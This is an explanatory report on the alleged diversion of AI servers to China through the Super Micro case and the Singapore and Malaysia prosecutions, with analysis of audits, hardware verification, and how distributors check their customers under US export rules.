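On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three people. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and director of Super Micro and its senior vice-president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Each faced three counts of conspiracy: to break export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the US government.

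The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, identified only as Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro as if for the firm's own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes, and they went on to China without any of those involved having a licence.

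The servers held B200, H100 and H200 accelerators, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which goes through the indictment.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that "massive quantities" went to China over that period, but they give a figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million of servers went there, about a fifth of the two-year total. News reports often mistakenly give the full $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled goods.

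The charges as summarised don't give the number of accelerators. At $45,000 each, the price that Megaspeed's Malaysian imports imply, $2.5 billion would buy about 55,000 accelerators, or nearly 7,000 servers with eight in each. The $510 million would buy about 1,400 servers. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers" reaching Chinese customers, which seems low unless each server cost more than $500,000. These rough numbers give an idea of how much hardware the auditors should have been able to find.

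If the charges are correct, Super Micro's records of these servers were mostly accurate. The serial numbers and parts lists were real, Company-1 bought the servers, and Super Micro delivered them to Southeast Asia, but the end user on file was false. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly supported that entry with forged documents, including leases meant to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for what it was buying.

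### How the audits allegedly failed

Super Micro's compliance team began an audit in late 2024 and put holds on shipments as Company-1's purchases grew, according to Fortune's (2026) account of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. The audit didn't stop the trade, and the busiest weeks described in the charges came several months later.

One message quoted in the indictment urged quick action "before May 13". The Biden administration's worldwide licensing rule was due to take effect that month, so many honest buyers were also in a hurry. A sudden jump in orders is therefore rather weak evidence of smuggling, though it is still a good reason to audit a customer.

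Chang is also accused of managing the auditors' access to Company-1's sites and arranging for a "friendly" auditor. Sun allegedly once gave an auditor photos and videos of replicas in place of the real servers. According to the indictment, as quoted by KION, that auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense instead of doing the audit.

Prosecutors say the defendants and their associates staged thousands of these "dummy" servers, which looked like Super Micro's products but did not work. When Super Micro carried out an audit in August 2025, some of the dummies were in a warehouse that Company-1 had rented, and the real servers had already gone to China.

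In December 2025 the Commerce Department planned its own check on Company-1's purchases. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and put the replicas back in Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Some news reports confuse this with the company's August audit, but the Justice Department mentions the hair dryer only when discussing the government's visit. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant also posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

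The people involved seem more important than the replicas, which get most of the attention. The compliance team allegedly had to argue with a co-founder whose job was to bring in sales, and relied on an auditor who preferred entertainment to the audit. Better labels would not have helped with either problem. Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, said that the defendants had deceived the company too. That is compatible with the charges but doesn't explain why the defendants could get shipments released.

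Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren concluded that sellers should not be checking themselves. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee four days after the indictment, they asked the Commerce Department to pause licences for advanced Nvidia hardware going to China and to intermediaries in Southeast Asia until it had verified the end users independently and in person. They also wanted buyers to make binding commitments that outsiders could audit, with the licence revoked automatically if a breach was proven.

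Using independent auditors would deal with the pressure from inside the company. Avellar and Grunewald suggest accredited private auditors, since the government has few inspectors, but no accreditation scheme exists yet. An outside auditor could still accept a customer's hospitality, especially if the seller was paying the auditor and wanted the sale to go ahead. Government officials made the December visit, and Sun and the other broker had allegedly prepared the same replicas for them. Both private auditors and government inspectors need a test that detects replicas.

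### The case as of December 2026

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The court will sentence him in September 2027. His plea makes it much harder to argue that no servers were diverted, but it doesn't prove what Liaw or Chang knew or did.

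Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond, Tom's Hardware reports. The judge first set his trial for 2 November 2026. The trial moved to March 2027 after his lawyer told the court that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena and that the company's response might produce documents useful to the defence, according to Rubenfeld's *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (2026). Chang has not appeared in court.

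On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive, to the case, charging him with conspiring with Liaw, Chang and others. The new indictment was the first in the case to name Megaspeed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says they diverted servers to China partly "on Behalf of Megaspeed and its Customers". According to Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026), Shao allegedly financed purchases for Megaspeed, helped arrange the shipments and used companies he controlled to hide who the orders were for. The Justice Department describes Shao and Chang as fugitives.

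Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants. It has previously denied wrongdoing.

The allegation about Shao suggests another reason Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's accelerators might have fallen short. If another company placed the orders, the server maker's records would list that company as the customer. Nobody has shown that this explains the missing 50,000. A server maker could look for such orders by searching its records for shared delivery addresses, contacts and sources of payment.

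Super Micro itself is not a defendant. It fired several employees in August 2026 after an internal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*. The company says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

The same month, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people with illegally exporting AI servers to China. One worked for Nvidia and two for Super Micro, as ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports. Those charges are also unproven. If they hold up, an auditor has to worry about the seller's staff as well as the buyer's paperwork, because some people who know how the seller checks its customers may be helping to evade those checks.

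### Stickers, software readings and working tests

An auditor inspecting a server in person can read its label, read its serial number through software or make it do some work. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking labels for tampering and testing whether equipment works. The Super Micro charges and the earlier reports of copied numbers are reasons to do both.

A sticker shows only that somebody put a label with that number on the object, so a matching sticker proves almost nothing if the customer is trying to deceive the auditor. A mismatched or damaged label is more useful, since it gives the auditor a reason to open the case. Checking stickers is still worthwhile because most customers are honest, and it is a quick way to find machines misplaced through carelessness.

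A number read from running hardware is better evidence. The machine has to switch on, and that alone would have exposed Company-1's replicas. If the software also lists eight accelerators whose numbers match the parts list, the auditor has checked the expensive parts as well as the case.

But the customer controls the software, and *The Information*'s report suggests that smugglers have edited these numbers too. A server's stored serial number can be changed because server makers need to rewrite it when a repair involves a new main board. The auditor can make forgery harder by starting the machine from a drive prepared by the server maker, although a determined customer might also have altered the hardware's built-in software.

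Nvidia's device keys offer a stronger check on the accelerator, but the auditor should first disconnect the server from any network. Otherwise a machine in a Malaysian warehouse could pass the auditor's random number to the real accelerator in Shanghai and show the auditor that accelerator's signature.

In a functional test, the auditor times a standard calculation and compares the speed with what eight B200s should achieve. A replica fails at once, and a server with older or fewer accelerators will be too slow. But the test doesn't identify the machine. A customer whose own B200s were in China could pass with eight others, perhaps borrowed from a neighbour, and the auditor would count these towards the customer's total.

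A signed answer and a functional test on a disconnected server would together establish that a particular set of accelerators was present and working in that room that day. An audit visit can prove little more than that. It doesn't show who will use the accelerators, and the owner can still move them afterwards.

Testing every server would be slow and, in a warehouse, probably impossible. Running a thousand servers with eight H100s each would take roughly eight megawatts, which no ordinary warehouse has. But an auditor who tests a sample needs only enough power for a few machines at a time. The auditor, not the customer, should choose which boxes to open, on the spot.

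Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking a customer at short notice to send back a randomly chosen chip. They rate this as highly effective, although nobody uses it yet for export controls. The server maker could examine the chip on its own premises with its own equipment, so a forged label or altered software would be of little use. If the chip was in China, the customer would have only a few days to retrieve it. Honest customers would dislike losing part of a working machine, so the server maker would probably have to send a replacement first.

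## How distributors and resellers check their customers

Unlike server makers, whose audits take place after delivery, distributors and resellers do most of their checking before a sale, while they can still refuse it. They look into a buyer's identity, owners, business and plans for the goods. The industry calls this a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a term it borrowed from banking. A reseller's files may also hold the only record of who the final customer is.

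### Checking an order for AI servers

Suppose a reseller in Singapore receives an order for 125 servers, each with eight H200 accelerators, from a Malaysian cloud company it has never dealt with. US guidance and ordinary practice suggest roughly how a careful reseller would check this customer, though no single law prescribes every step.

The reseller first asks for the buyer's full legal name, registration number, address and business licence, and compares them with the Malaysian company register. BIS also advises sellers to check when the buyer was incorporated, for example whether it was after October 2022. The chip controls began that month, so a company founded later may exist to get around them.

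The reseller then has to trace who owns the buyer, because a Malaysian company with a Chinese parent faces much the same restrictions as a buyer in China. If the register shows that a company in the British Virgin Islands holds 70% of the buyer, the reseller needs to ask who owns that company. Many sellers don't trace ownership this far. According to Avellar and Grunewald, exporters mostly collect what customers declare about themselves, such as affiliations and financial statements, and only sometimes compare it with a local registry.

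The reseller then runs the names of the buyer, its owners and its directors through screening software, which compares them with the Entity List and other US government lists. These include the Denied Persons List, of people and firms barred from taking part in US exports; the Unverified List, of parties whose details BIS could not confirm; and the Treasury's sanctions lists. Names can be spelled several ways, so the software also reports near matches, and an employee has to decide whether each one is the listed party. BIS suggests comparing addresses as well, because a new company may share an office with a listed one.

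A clean screening result may only mean that the government hasn't acted yet. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it, and a reseller that checked the list in between would not have found the name. BIS also removes names, as it did in November 2025 with one Chinese company belonging to Arrow, a major distributor, and six names connected with Arrow's Hong Kong business (BIS, 2025). A reseller therefore needs to record the date of each search along with the result.

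It is harder to judge whether an order fits the customer's line of business for AI servers than for most goods. BIS's stock example of a mismatch is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, but a cloud company could plausibly use any number of servers. The reseller can still ask who the company's customers are and how it will pay tens of millions of dollars. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of this kind of cross-check as low, because a smuggler can set up or buy a company whose business fits the order.

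The reseller should then find out where the servers will run. At the rate of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, the 1,000 H200s in this order need about one megawatt. BIS recommends getting a written statement from the data centre that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. It lists several red flags, or warning signs, to do with the site:

- The data centre does not or cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space.
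- The seller cannot find out the final delivery or installation address.
- A cloud company does not or cannot confirm that none of its users have their headquarters in China.
- The address is a home, and the order is too large for personal use.
- The supposed end user's address is a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company.

BIS recommends extra scrutiny for data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers, and calls site visits or independent auditors best practice. A letter from the data centre is useful because it comes from somebody other than the buyer, as long as the reseller finds the data centre's contact details independently. If the buyer owns the data centre, the letter adds little, and a contract with the electricity company would be better evidence.

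Finally, the buyer signs an end-user statement. BIS suggests that the buyer state whether it will use the servers, keep them in stock, resell them or rent out time on them, and name the next customer if there is one. BIS also suggests including the installation address and the headquarters of the ultimate parent. The reseller compares these answers with what it has already found. The statement may still be false, as prosecutors say it was for the servers sold to Company-1.

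A compliance officer, preferably one who earns no commission on the sale, then approves the order, refuses it or asks for more information. This order would also need a US licence. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and added a licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if certain reports are made. Before then, the seller's own check was often the main obstacle to diversion through Malaysia.

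The file should contain the register extracts, the search results, the data centre's letter, the end-user statement, the decision and any correspondence about red flags. It will list the model and quantity but probably not the serial numbers, because the reseller checks the customer before anyone picks the servers from stock. To find the serial numbers, an inspector would have to use the order number to trace the delivery note, which may not list them.

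### The knowledge standard

How much checking a seller has to do depends largely on its "knowledge" of the user, use and destination. Under the rules, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a person deliberately avoids the facts. In *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, lawyers at Hughes Hubbard interpret the agency's May 2025 guidance as preparation for more cases based on high probability.

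Under BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, a seller should look for red flags in the information that reaches it. If there are none, it can generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to verify it. If there are any, it must inquire and then reconsider everything it has learned. It may go ahead if the answers explain the red flags. Otherwise it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a licence application.

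This gives a smuggler a fairly clear target. If the papers are complete and consistent, the seller may be entitled to stop there.

BIS tries to limit this with a rule against "self-blinding", which means cutting off information that would normally reach the company. Its example is a firm that tells its sales staff to keep customers from discussing the end use. BIS can also treat what one employee knows as the company's knowledge, so if a buyer tells a salesman that the servers are going to Shenzhen, the company may be liable even if he never passes it on. A company may also be self-blinding if it has no procedures for getting such information to senior staff. But the rule is mainly about not blocking information, and it is much less clear whether it covers a reseller that has simply never asked customers about power supplies.

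One of BIS's red flags concerns uncertainty about a product's ultimate owner or user. BIS says a seller should resolve any such uncertainty before shipping, and names advanced computing products among those where it would expect the seller to know. Its main example is chipmaking equipment shipped to a distributor that has no factory. This red flag is awkward for distributors generally, because one that orders accelerators for stock isn't their end user either and may not yet know who will be. Taken literally, the guidance would require an explanation for most such orders before the supplier could ship.

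The November 2026 BIS rule goes further than the older guidance by requiring chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. This supports a new control on remote access, under which a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in those countries.

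According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for chips. An H100 or H200 scores just under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. The Malaysian company in the example would exceed it by renting its entire order to Chinese customers. To comply, the reseller has to ask about the buyer's customers, which few sellers had much reason to record before.

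### What the large distributors ask

The three large distributors publish some of their forms and contract terms. In these documents, they mostly ask resellers to promise to obey the law and to take responsibility for the next sale.

Arrow's *Reseller End Use and Export Compliance Certification (EUC) Instructions* (2023) includes a one-page form for the reseller to sign. The reseller gives its own address, website and line of business, and certifies that "to its knowledge" the goods will not go to listed parties, embargoed countries or forbidden military uses. It also promises, without that qualification, that nobody will use them for supercomputers in China. One form can cover all the reseller's offices worldwide and lasts three years unless the reseller's circumstances change. The form has no space for an end user's name or a data centre's address, so a reseller could sign it long before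 finding the customer for a particular server.

Ingram Micro also passes the task to its customers. Under its *Trade Compliance and Export Requirements*, customers promise to run an export compliance programme, avoid listed parties, keep sales records and tell their own buyers that the goods may need a licence. Its older *Trade Compliance Information Sheet* (2014), for Middle Eastern customers, stated more bluntly that resellers were responsible for making sure their sales were legal and had to cover Ingram Micro's fines and costs if they broke their promises.

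TD Synnex's *Statement of Assurance* is similar, and a buyer signs it for everything it has bought or will buy. The company's *Terms and Conditions of Sale*, which cover the United States and Canada, give it much stronger powers. TD Synnex can decline an order for any reason, audit a buyer's transaction records and contact the buyer's customers and end users. Buyers must report changes of ownership, and their payment details must match their account. With these powers, TD Synnex could trace a server at least one step beyond the reseller, although the contract doesn't show how often it does so.

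Under the same terms, TD Synnex hands over goods sold internationally at its own logistics centre, or to the first carrier if the supplier ships them directly. A freight company working for the buyer may collect them, in which case TD Synnex would have proof of collection but not necessarily proof that the goods reached the declared country.

Smaller sellers have similar forms. The *Export Compliance Certification & End-Use Statement* (2026) from xByte Technologies, a Florida reseller, is specifically for Nvidia products. The customer promises not to send them to China, to keep records of where they go, and to show xByte those records on request. The customer fills in only its name and address, the date, and its representative's name, title and signature. The form has no questions about owners, the installation site or, despite its title, the intended use. Smith, a distributor of electronic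 components, forbids unauthorised transfers of advanced computing products in its terms. This warns buyers that these products are subject to special restrictions, but the clause doesn't collect any identifying information.

Published forms are only part of a company's checks, and a distributor may well ask for much more when a customer orders a hundred AI servers. TD Synnex says in its data protection terms that it may process end users' personal data to screen them against lists of denied parties, so it receives some end users' names. Still, a general form is a poor substitute for the statement BIS suggests for each order.

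### Sell-through reports and deal registration

Distributors also pass end users' names back to suppliers for commercial reasons. A supplier that sells to a distributor can't tell from its own invoices whether the goods have reached customers or are still in a warehouse, so it commonly asks for sell-through reports, also known as point-of-sale reports. Every week or month, the distributor sends a file listing the product, quantity, date and buyer for its sales. The file often includes the end customer's name and location, and occasionally serial numbers.

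Suppliers use the reports to forecast demand and to work out which of their own sales staff have earned commission. They also need the reports to pay rebates. For example, a server maker might agree to a special price for a university. The distributor, which has already paid the normal price for the servers, sells them at the lower price and claims back the difference. The server maker will want evidence that the university was the customer.

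A reseller that has found a likely customer can register the deal with its supplier before the sale, giving the customer's name, the products, the quantity and the expected date. If the supplier accepts, the reseller typically gets a better price than rivals who approach the same customer later. The supplier has to know who the customer is, because otherwise two resellers could register the same project.

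An honest reseller can therefore lose money by giving a wrong or incomplete name. Under its terms, TD Synnex passes suppliers' discounts and marketing funds on to its buyers, and can take the money back if the supplier demands it or never pays. Buyers also agree to give the supplier end users' personal information when it is needed to use a product. This would naturally cover software such as Nvidia AI Enterprise, which TD Synnex sells with the hardware, according to its *Why NVIDIA and TDS* (2025). But a customer that buys servers and uses free software might never need to give Nvidia its name.

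The reports go to whichever company supplied the distributor. If that company is a server maker, Nvidia will see the end user's name only if the server maker passes it on or the reseller also registers the deal with Nvidia. Resellers sometimes hide their customers' names from suppliers because they fear losing those customers, and they may enter their own name instead. A registration records only a planned purchase, and the customer may buy fewer servers or none.

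Shortages probably make the records worse. A reseller that can sell every server it gets at full price has little reason to register a deal for the discount. A smuggler can forgo the discount, or get it by registering a plausible front company as the customer. Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips was incomplete, which suggests that its partners' reports can have gaps even for a very large customer.

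Sell-through reports could be more useful for counting chips than for finding end users. If a distributor bought 10,000 accelerators and has 1,500 left, its reports should account for the other 8,500. An inspector could check the number bought against the designer's invoices and the number left against the stock in the warehouse. If the reports covered fewer than 8,500, the inspector would know that sales were missing, even without yet knowing who the buyers were.

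### Where the checks fall short

A check before sale can't establish what the buyer will do afterwards. The Malaysian company might be honest when it signs, then sell its servers to a Chinese group a year later. The November 2026 rule partly covers such changes. If a data centre starts providing a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies after the original export, its owner or operator needs a licence. But the reseller may never hear about the change, in which case its file will still describe the original plan.

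Each seller also tends to check only the next buyer. A distributor can correctly conclude that a reseller is a real business, and that reseller can do the same for a second reseller. If the second reseller then sells to a front company, the records of the first two checks will be accurate but of little help. TD Synnex's audit clause binds its own buyer but not the buyer's customers. In principle, the US rules apply to the goods wherever they go, so a foreign reseller can be liable for an illegal resale. But Avellar and Grunewald note that Nvidia and the server makers aren't responsible for the resale unless they knew the reseller intended it.

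The sellers closest to the end user are often the worst equipped to investigate their customers. A reseller with a dozen staff may have only a signed form and a copy of an invoice, without the lawyers and screening software that a large distributor can afford.

Sellers also have a financial incentive not to check too closely. The order in the example might be the reseller's largest of the year, and the salesman who brought it in won't want to hear about shareholders in the British Virgin Islands. TD Synnex has a programme to help resellers expand their Nvidia business, which is normal but means that the company checking resellers also wants them to sell more. A seller can still get out of a bad deal. Arrow ECS's *Terms and Conditions*, for example, allow it to cancel an order it has already accepted if export conditions prevent delivery. The risk of prosecution gives sellers a strong reason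 to refuse an obvious smuggler, but a weaker reason to investigate a customer who only seems a bit odd.

A refusal may not stop the buyer either, who can take the same papers to another reseller that has no routine way to learn of the first refusal.

### Ownership screening and independent audits

Avellar and Grunewald think that sellers could check their customers considerably better within about a year. For high-risk orders, they want exporters to collect the buyer's full ownership structure, the names of its directors and large shareholders, the intended use and the site's address. Automated services such as WireScreen would then search corporate filings for links to restricted companies. The exporter would send BIS the supporting papers and a standard form stating that it had verified the owners and resolved any red flags.

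This would deal with the common case in which a restricted company buys through a subsidiary with a different name. Screening only the buyer's name would miss the link, but a search of its shareholders could find it. BIS has tried to make sellers do more to check ownership. A red flag it added in September 2025 required a seller that knows a foreign buyer has an owner on the Entity List to find out how much that owner holds. If the seller could not, it had to obtain any licence the listing calls for. BIS suspended the provision for a year in November 2025.

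Ownership searches depend on the data behind them, as Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge, and a service with old or incomplete records can miss a well-hidden owner. Searches will also miss a front company that has no restricted owner. The companies that Shuwei Shao allegedly used to hide Megaspeed's orders may have been such fronts. In these cases, the reseller would learn more by asking where the buyer's money came from than by checking its shareholders.

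Their second proposal is an independent audit of the KYC files for any customer that buys more than a set number of chips in 12 months. An accredited auditor or screening service would write a standard-format report covering the customer's owners, sites, intended use and red flags, and the exporter would submit it. BIS software would compare the reports with export licences and shipment records, and flag any large customer without a report. Officials would then review the riskiest cases.

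Sellers would have a reason not to report that a customer had crossed the threshold, so the comparison with shipment records matters. A buyer could also stay below the threshold by splitting its order among several resellers. BIS would notice this only if it added up purchases across sellers and recognised which companies were related.

Avellar and Grunewald rate both measures as not invasive and medium in effectiveness, meaning that they give meaningful assurance but a sophisticated adversary could evade them. Site inspections rate higher for effectiveness but are far more intrusive. The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's own judgement, which they have not tested. They class better KYC as an established method and the audits as a modest adaptation of one. Some chip factories already have to send BIS quarterly KYC reports on the companies whose chips they make, which provides a partial model.

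A medium rating seems about right for audits, and perhaps slightly too high for ownership searches against a well-funded smuggler. Audits would address sparse customer records and the temptation to approve a lucrative order, because a reseller is more likely to ask awkward questions if an outsider will read the answers. Companies can start without waiting for BIS. Elizabeth Warren asked in her June 2026 letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, whether Nvidia's audit committee had used external auditors to evaluate the company's export compliance.

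Neither proposal would show whether the servers stayed where the customer said they would. But a standard report that had to include the site's address would give inspectors a location to visit, which Arrow's and xByte's forms don't. If every seller in a chain filed one, BIS could also compare the reports to see where a server's declared user changed between sales.

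## The prosecutions over servers sent through Singapore and Malaysia

Prosecutors in Singapore are trying to prove that one group of companies gave server makers false end-user names for more than a year. The servers went on to Malaysia, where the authorities have been investigating since 2025 but have announced no findings. US prosecutors have brought separate cases over other shipments, some of which went through Malaysia or Thailand.

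### From the tip to the latest charges

The Singapore case began with an anonymous tip that servers that might contain Nvidia chips were going to Malaysia and possibly on to an unknown destination, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025) reports that police and customs officers raided 22 locations on 26 February 2025, arrested nine people and seized paper and electronic records. Prosecutors charged three men the next day.

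Two of them, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, were the chief executive and head of sales of Aperia International, a Singapore company. The third, Li Ming, allegedly controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life.

A few days later, K. Shanmugam, Singapore's home affairs minister, said that Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them to Malaysia (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam, Minister for Home Affairs*, 2025). He did not know how many servers there were or whether they had stayed in Malaysia, and he said only that they might contain Nvidia chips. Dell's and Super Micro's parts lists should have quickly shown whether they did. Singapore had already asked the United States for documents.

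Police also seized 42 electronic devices and began going through bank statements, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore expands charges in server fraud case*. Prosecutors told a court early on that the case involved $390 million of transactions, according to The Star's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*.

In April 2026, more than a year after the previous charges, prosecutors charged Jenny Lim, Aperia International's chief financial officer, with conspiring with Wei and Woon to defraud Dell. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026), the alleged lie was that Aperia International would be the end user of the servers.

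The case grew in July 2026. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), Wei, Lim and Woon allegedly made similar false statements to Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025, each time naming a company in the Aperia group as the end user. Prosecutors also charged three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life. These were the first companies charged in the investigation.

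The July charges include money laundering. Wei allegedly put about S$38 million of criminal proceeds towards a S$55 million house, which the police have barred him from selling. He faces 11 charges in all, according to Alkhatib (2026) in *Nvidia chips case*. Hess (2026) reports in *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* that he has pleaded not guilty.

On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two companies where he was an executive, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. Prosecutors allege that the two companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, and had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of fraud. Shi and the companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server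 Case* (2026). The charges against the five people and six companies are still unproven.

The 917 servers are the best indication so far of how much hardware was involved. If each held eight accelerators, there were about 7,300 accelerators in total. Megaspeed's imports imply a price of $45,000 an accelerator. At that price, $390 million would buy roughly 1,080 such servers, so the 917 could be most of the trade that prosecutors first described. The comparison is loose because the $390 million figure dates from before the charges over Asus, and older servers would have cost less.

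The charges against Shi also suggest how the police might prove the earlier charges. If Aperia International told its suppliers that it would use the servers itself, and then sold 917 of them, its sales invoices contradicted its end-user statements. Aperia and its customers held the invoices, but a supplier could have compared them with the statements it held if its contract let it inspect a buyer's sales records, as TD Synnex's terms do.

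### Why the charge is fraud

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. The Ministry of Home Affairs restated this policy in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). A Singapore prosecutor therefore can't charge a company just for breaking the US rules on Nvidia chips.

Lying to a supplier can be fraud, which Shanmugam described as making false statements to get somebody to do what they otherwise would not have done. The offence carries up to 20 years in prison. Dell and Super Micro ask who will use a server partly because US rules forbid some sales, so a false answer can persuade them to ship a server they would otherwise have withheld. According to the charge sheets quoted in techpartner.news' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*, the men assured the suppliers that the items would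 go only to the authorised recipients.

This makes the case easier to prove. Prosecutors have to show that the defendants lied to a supplier about who would use the servers. Emails and signed forms can show what the defendants told the supplier, and resale invoices can show that it was untrue. Prosecutors don't have to show that the servers reached China or that the chips inside exceeded a US threshold.

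It also means that a conviction might not reveal where the servers are, because a court could find that Aperia was never the end user without identifying who was.

Shanmugam had at first said that Singapore's government might also be a victim, because customs papers might have given the wrong final destination. The police said that Customs was looking into possible offences under two trade laws. The fraud charges announced since then concern statements to suppliers rather than customs papers. One likely reason is that a declaration naming Malaysia is false only if the servers were meant for somewhere else. To prove that, Singapore would probably need evidence from Malaysia or the final buyer.

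Police allege that Li falsely told Super Micro twice in November 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life planned to keep the servers and lease them out, and that he posed as an employee of a company he controlled. Leasing is a useful cover story because it explains why a small company wants expensive servers it has no use for itself, and the company can plausibly say it hasn't found customers yet. A supplier could respond by asking for the address where the servers will be housed and requiring the lessor to report each lease.

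### Singapore's requests for foreign records

Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed also began in February 2025. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, without the servers entering the Singapore market. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations. They could establish little from documents in Singapore, so they had to compare the declarations with records in the countries where the servers started and ended up.

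The ministry says Super Micro gave only limited cooperation. Singapore raised this with US authorities on 7 July 2025 and has repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help since September 2025. By November 2026 it had still received little. US prosecutors were preparing their own case against people linked to Super Micro for at least part of that time and may have been reluctant to share evidence.

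The two countries' investigators also started separately. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but Singapore says it learned of US interest only on 24 June 2025, when US officials came to carry out their check. By then, its own investigation had been under way for four months.

In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to establish that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. The decision doesn't show that the servers stayed in Malaysia, because the police still lacked the foreign records that might have shown whether they did.

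Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in the country since the investigation began. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed this the day after the US blacklisted the company, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

### Malaysia's investigation and permit rule

In early March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, said that nothing so far indicated that servers with Nvidia chips had come to Malaysia from Singapore (Free Malaysia Today, *No reports to indicate M’sian link in Nvidia AI chip fraud case*, 2025). He added that the police, customs and other agencies had begun to investigate.

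Less than two weeks later, his ministry said that nobody had broken the Strategic Trade Act 2010, Malaysia's main export control law, because the Act's list of controlled items did not include AI chips. In written replies quoted in The Star's *No violation of STA 2010 in recent Nvidia case* (2025), the ministry also explained why it hesitated to add them. Every export of a listed item needs a permit, even one to the United States, so listing the chips would also affect American manufacturers in Malaysia. The ministry noted that Singapore and Thailand did not control the chips either, and that Malaysia does not recognise sanctions without UN backing.

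Because traders could send AI servers out of Malaysia without a strategic trade permit, officials had no permit applications to search when Singapore asked where the servers had gone. They would have had to rely on ordinary customs declarations, bank records and local companies' files.

Police nevertheless opened an investigation under the same Act in April 2025. The home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, said in November 2026 that they were looking at whether smugglers had used Malaysia as a transit hub or worked through local companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). The central bank, the tax authority and customs are also involved. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026) reports that Saifuddin called the investigation very complex and declined to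 say whether it had uncovered evidence supporting the allegations.

In a statement to parliament a few days later, the deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, announced a review of whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into or through Malaysia, and whether those shipments were lawful (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Shanmugam had asked Malaysia essentially the same question about the Singapore servers 20 months earlier, and there is still no public answer.

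In the meantime, Malaysia's trade ministry announced on 14 July 2025 that anyone moving high-performance AI chips of US origin out of or through the country would need a permit. This includes transshipment, the transfer of goods from one ship or aircraft to another on the way to somewhere else. The ministry relied on the Strategic Trade Act's catch-all clause, which covers items not on the control list. The clause also requires traders to give at least 30 days' notice before shipping an unlisted item if they know or have reason to suspect that someone will misuse it.

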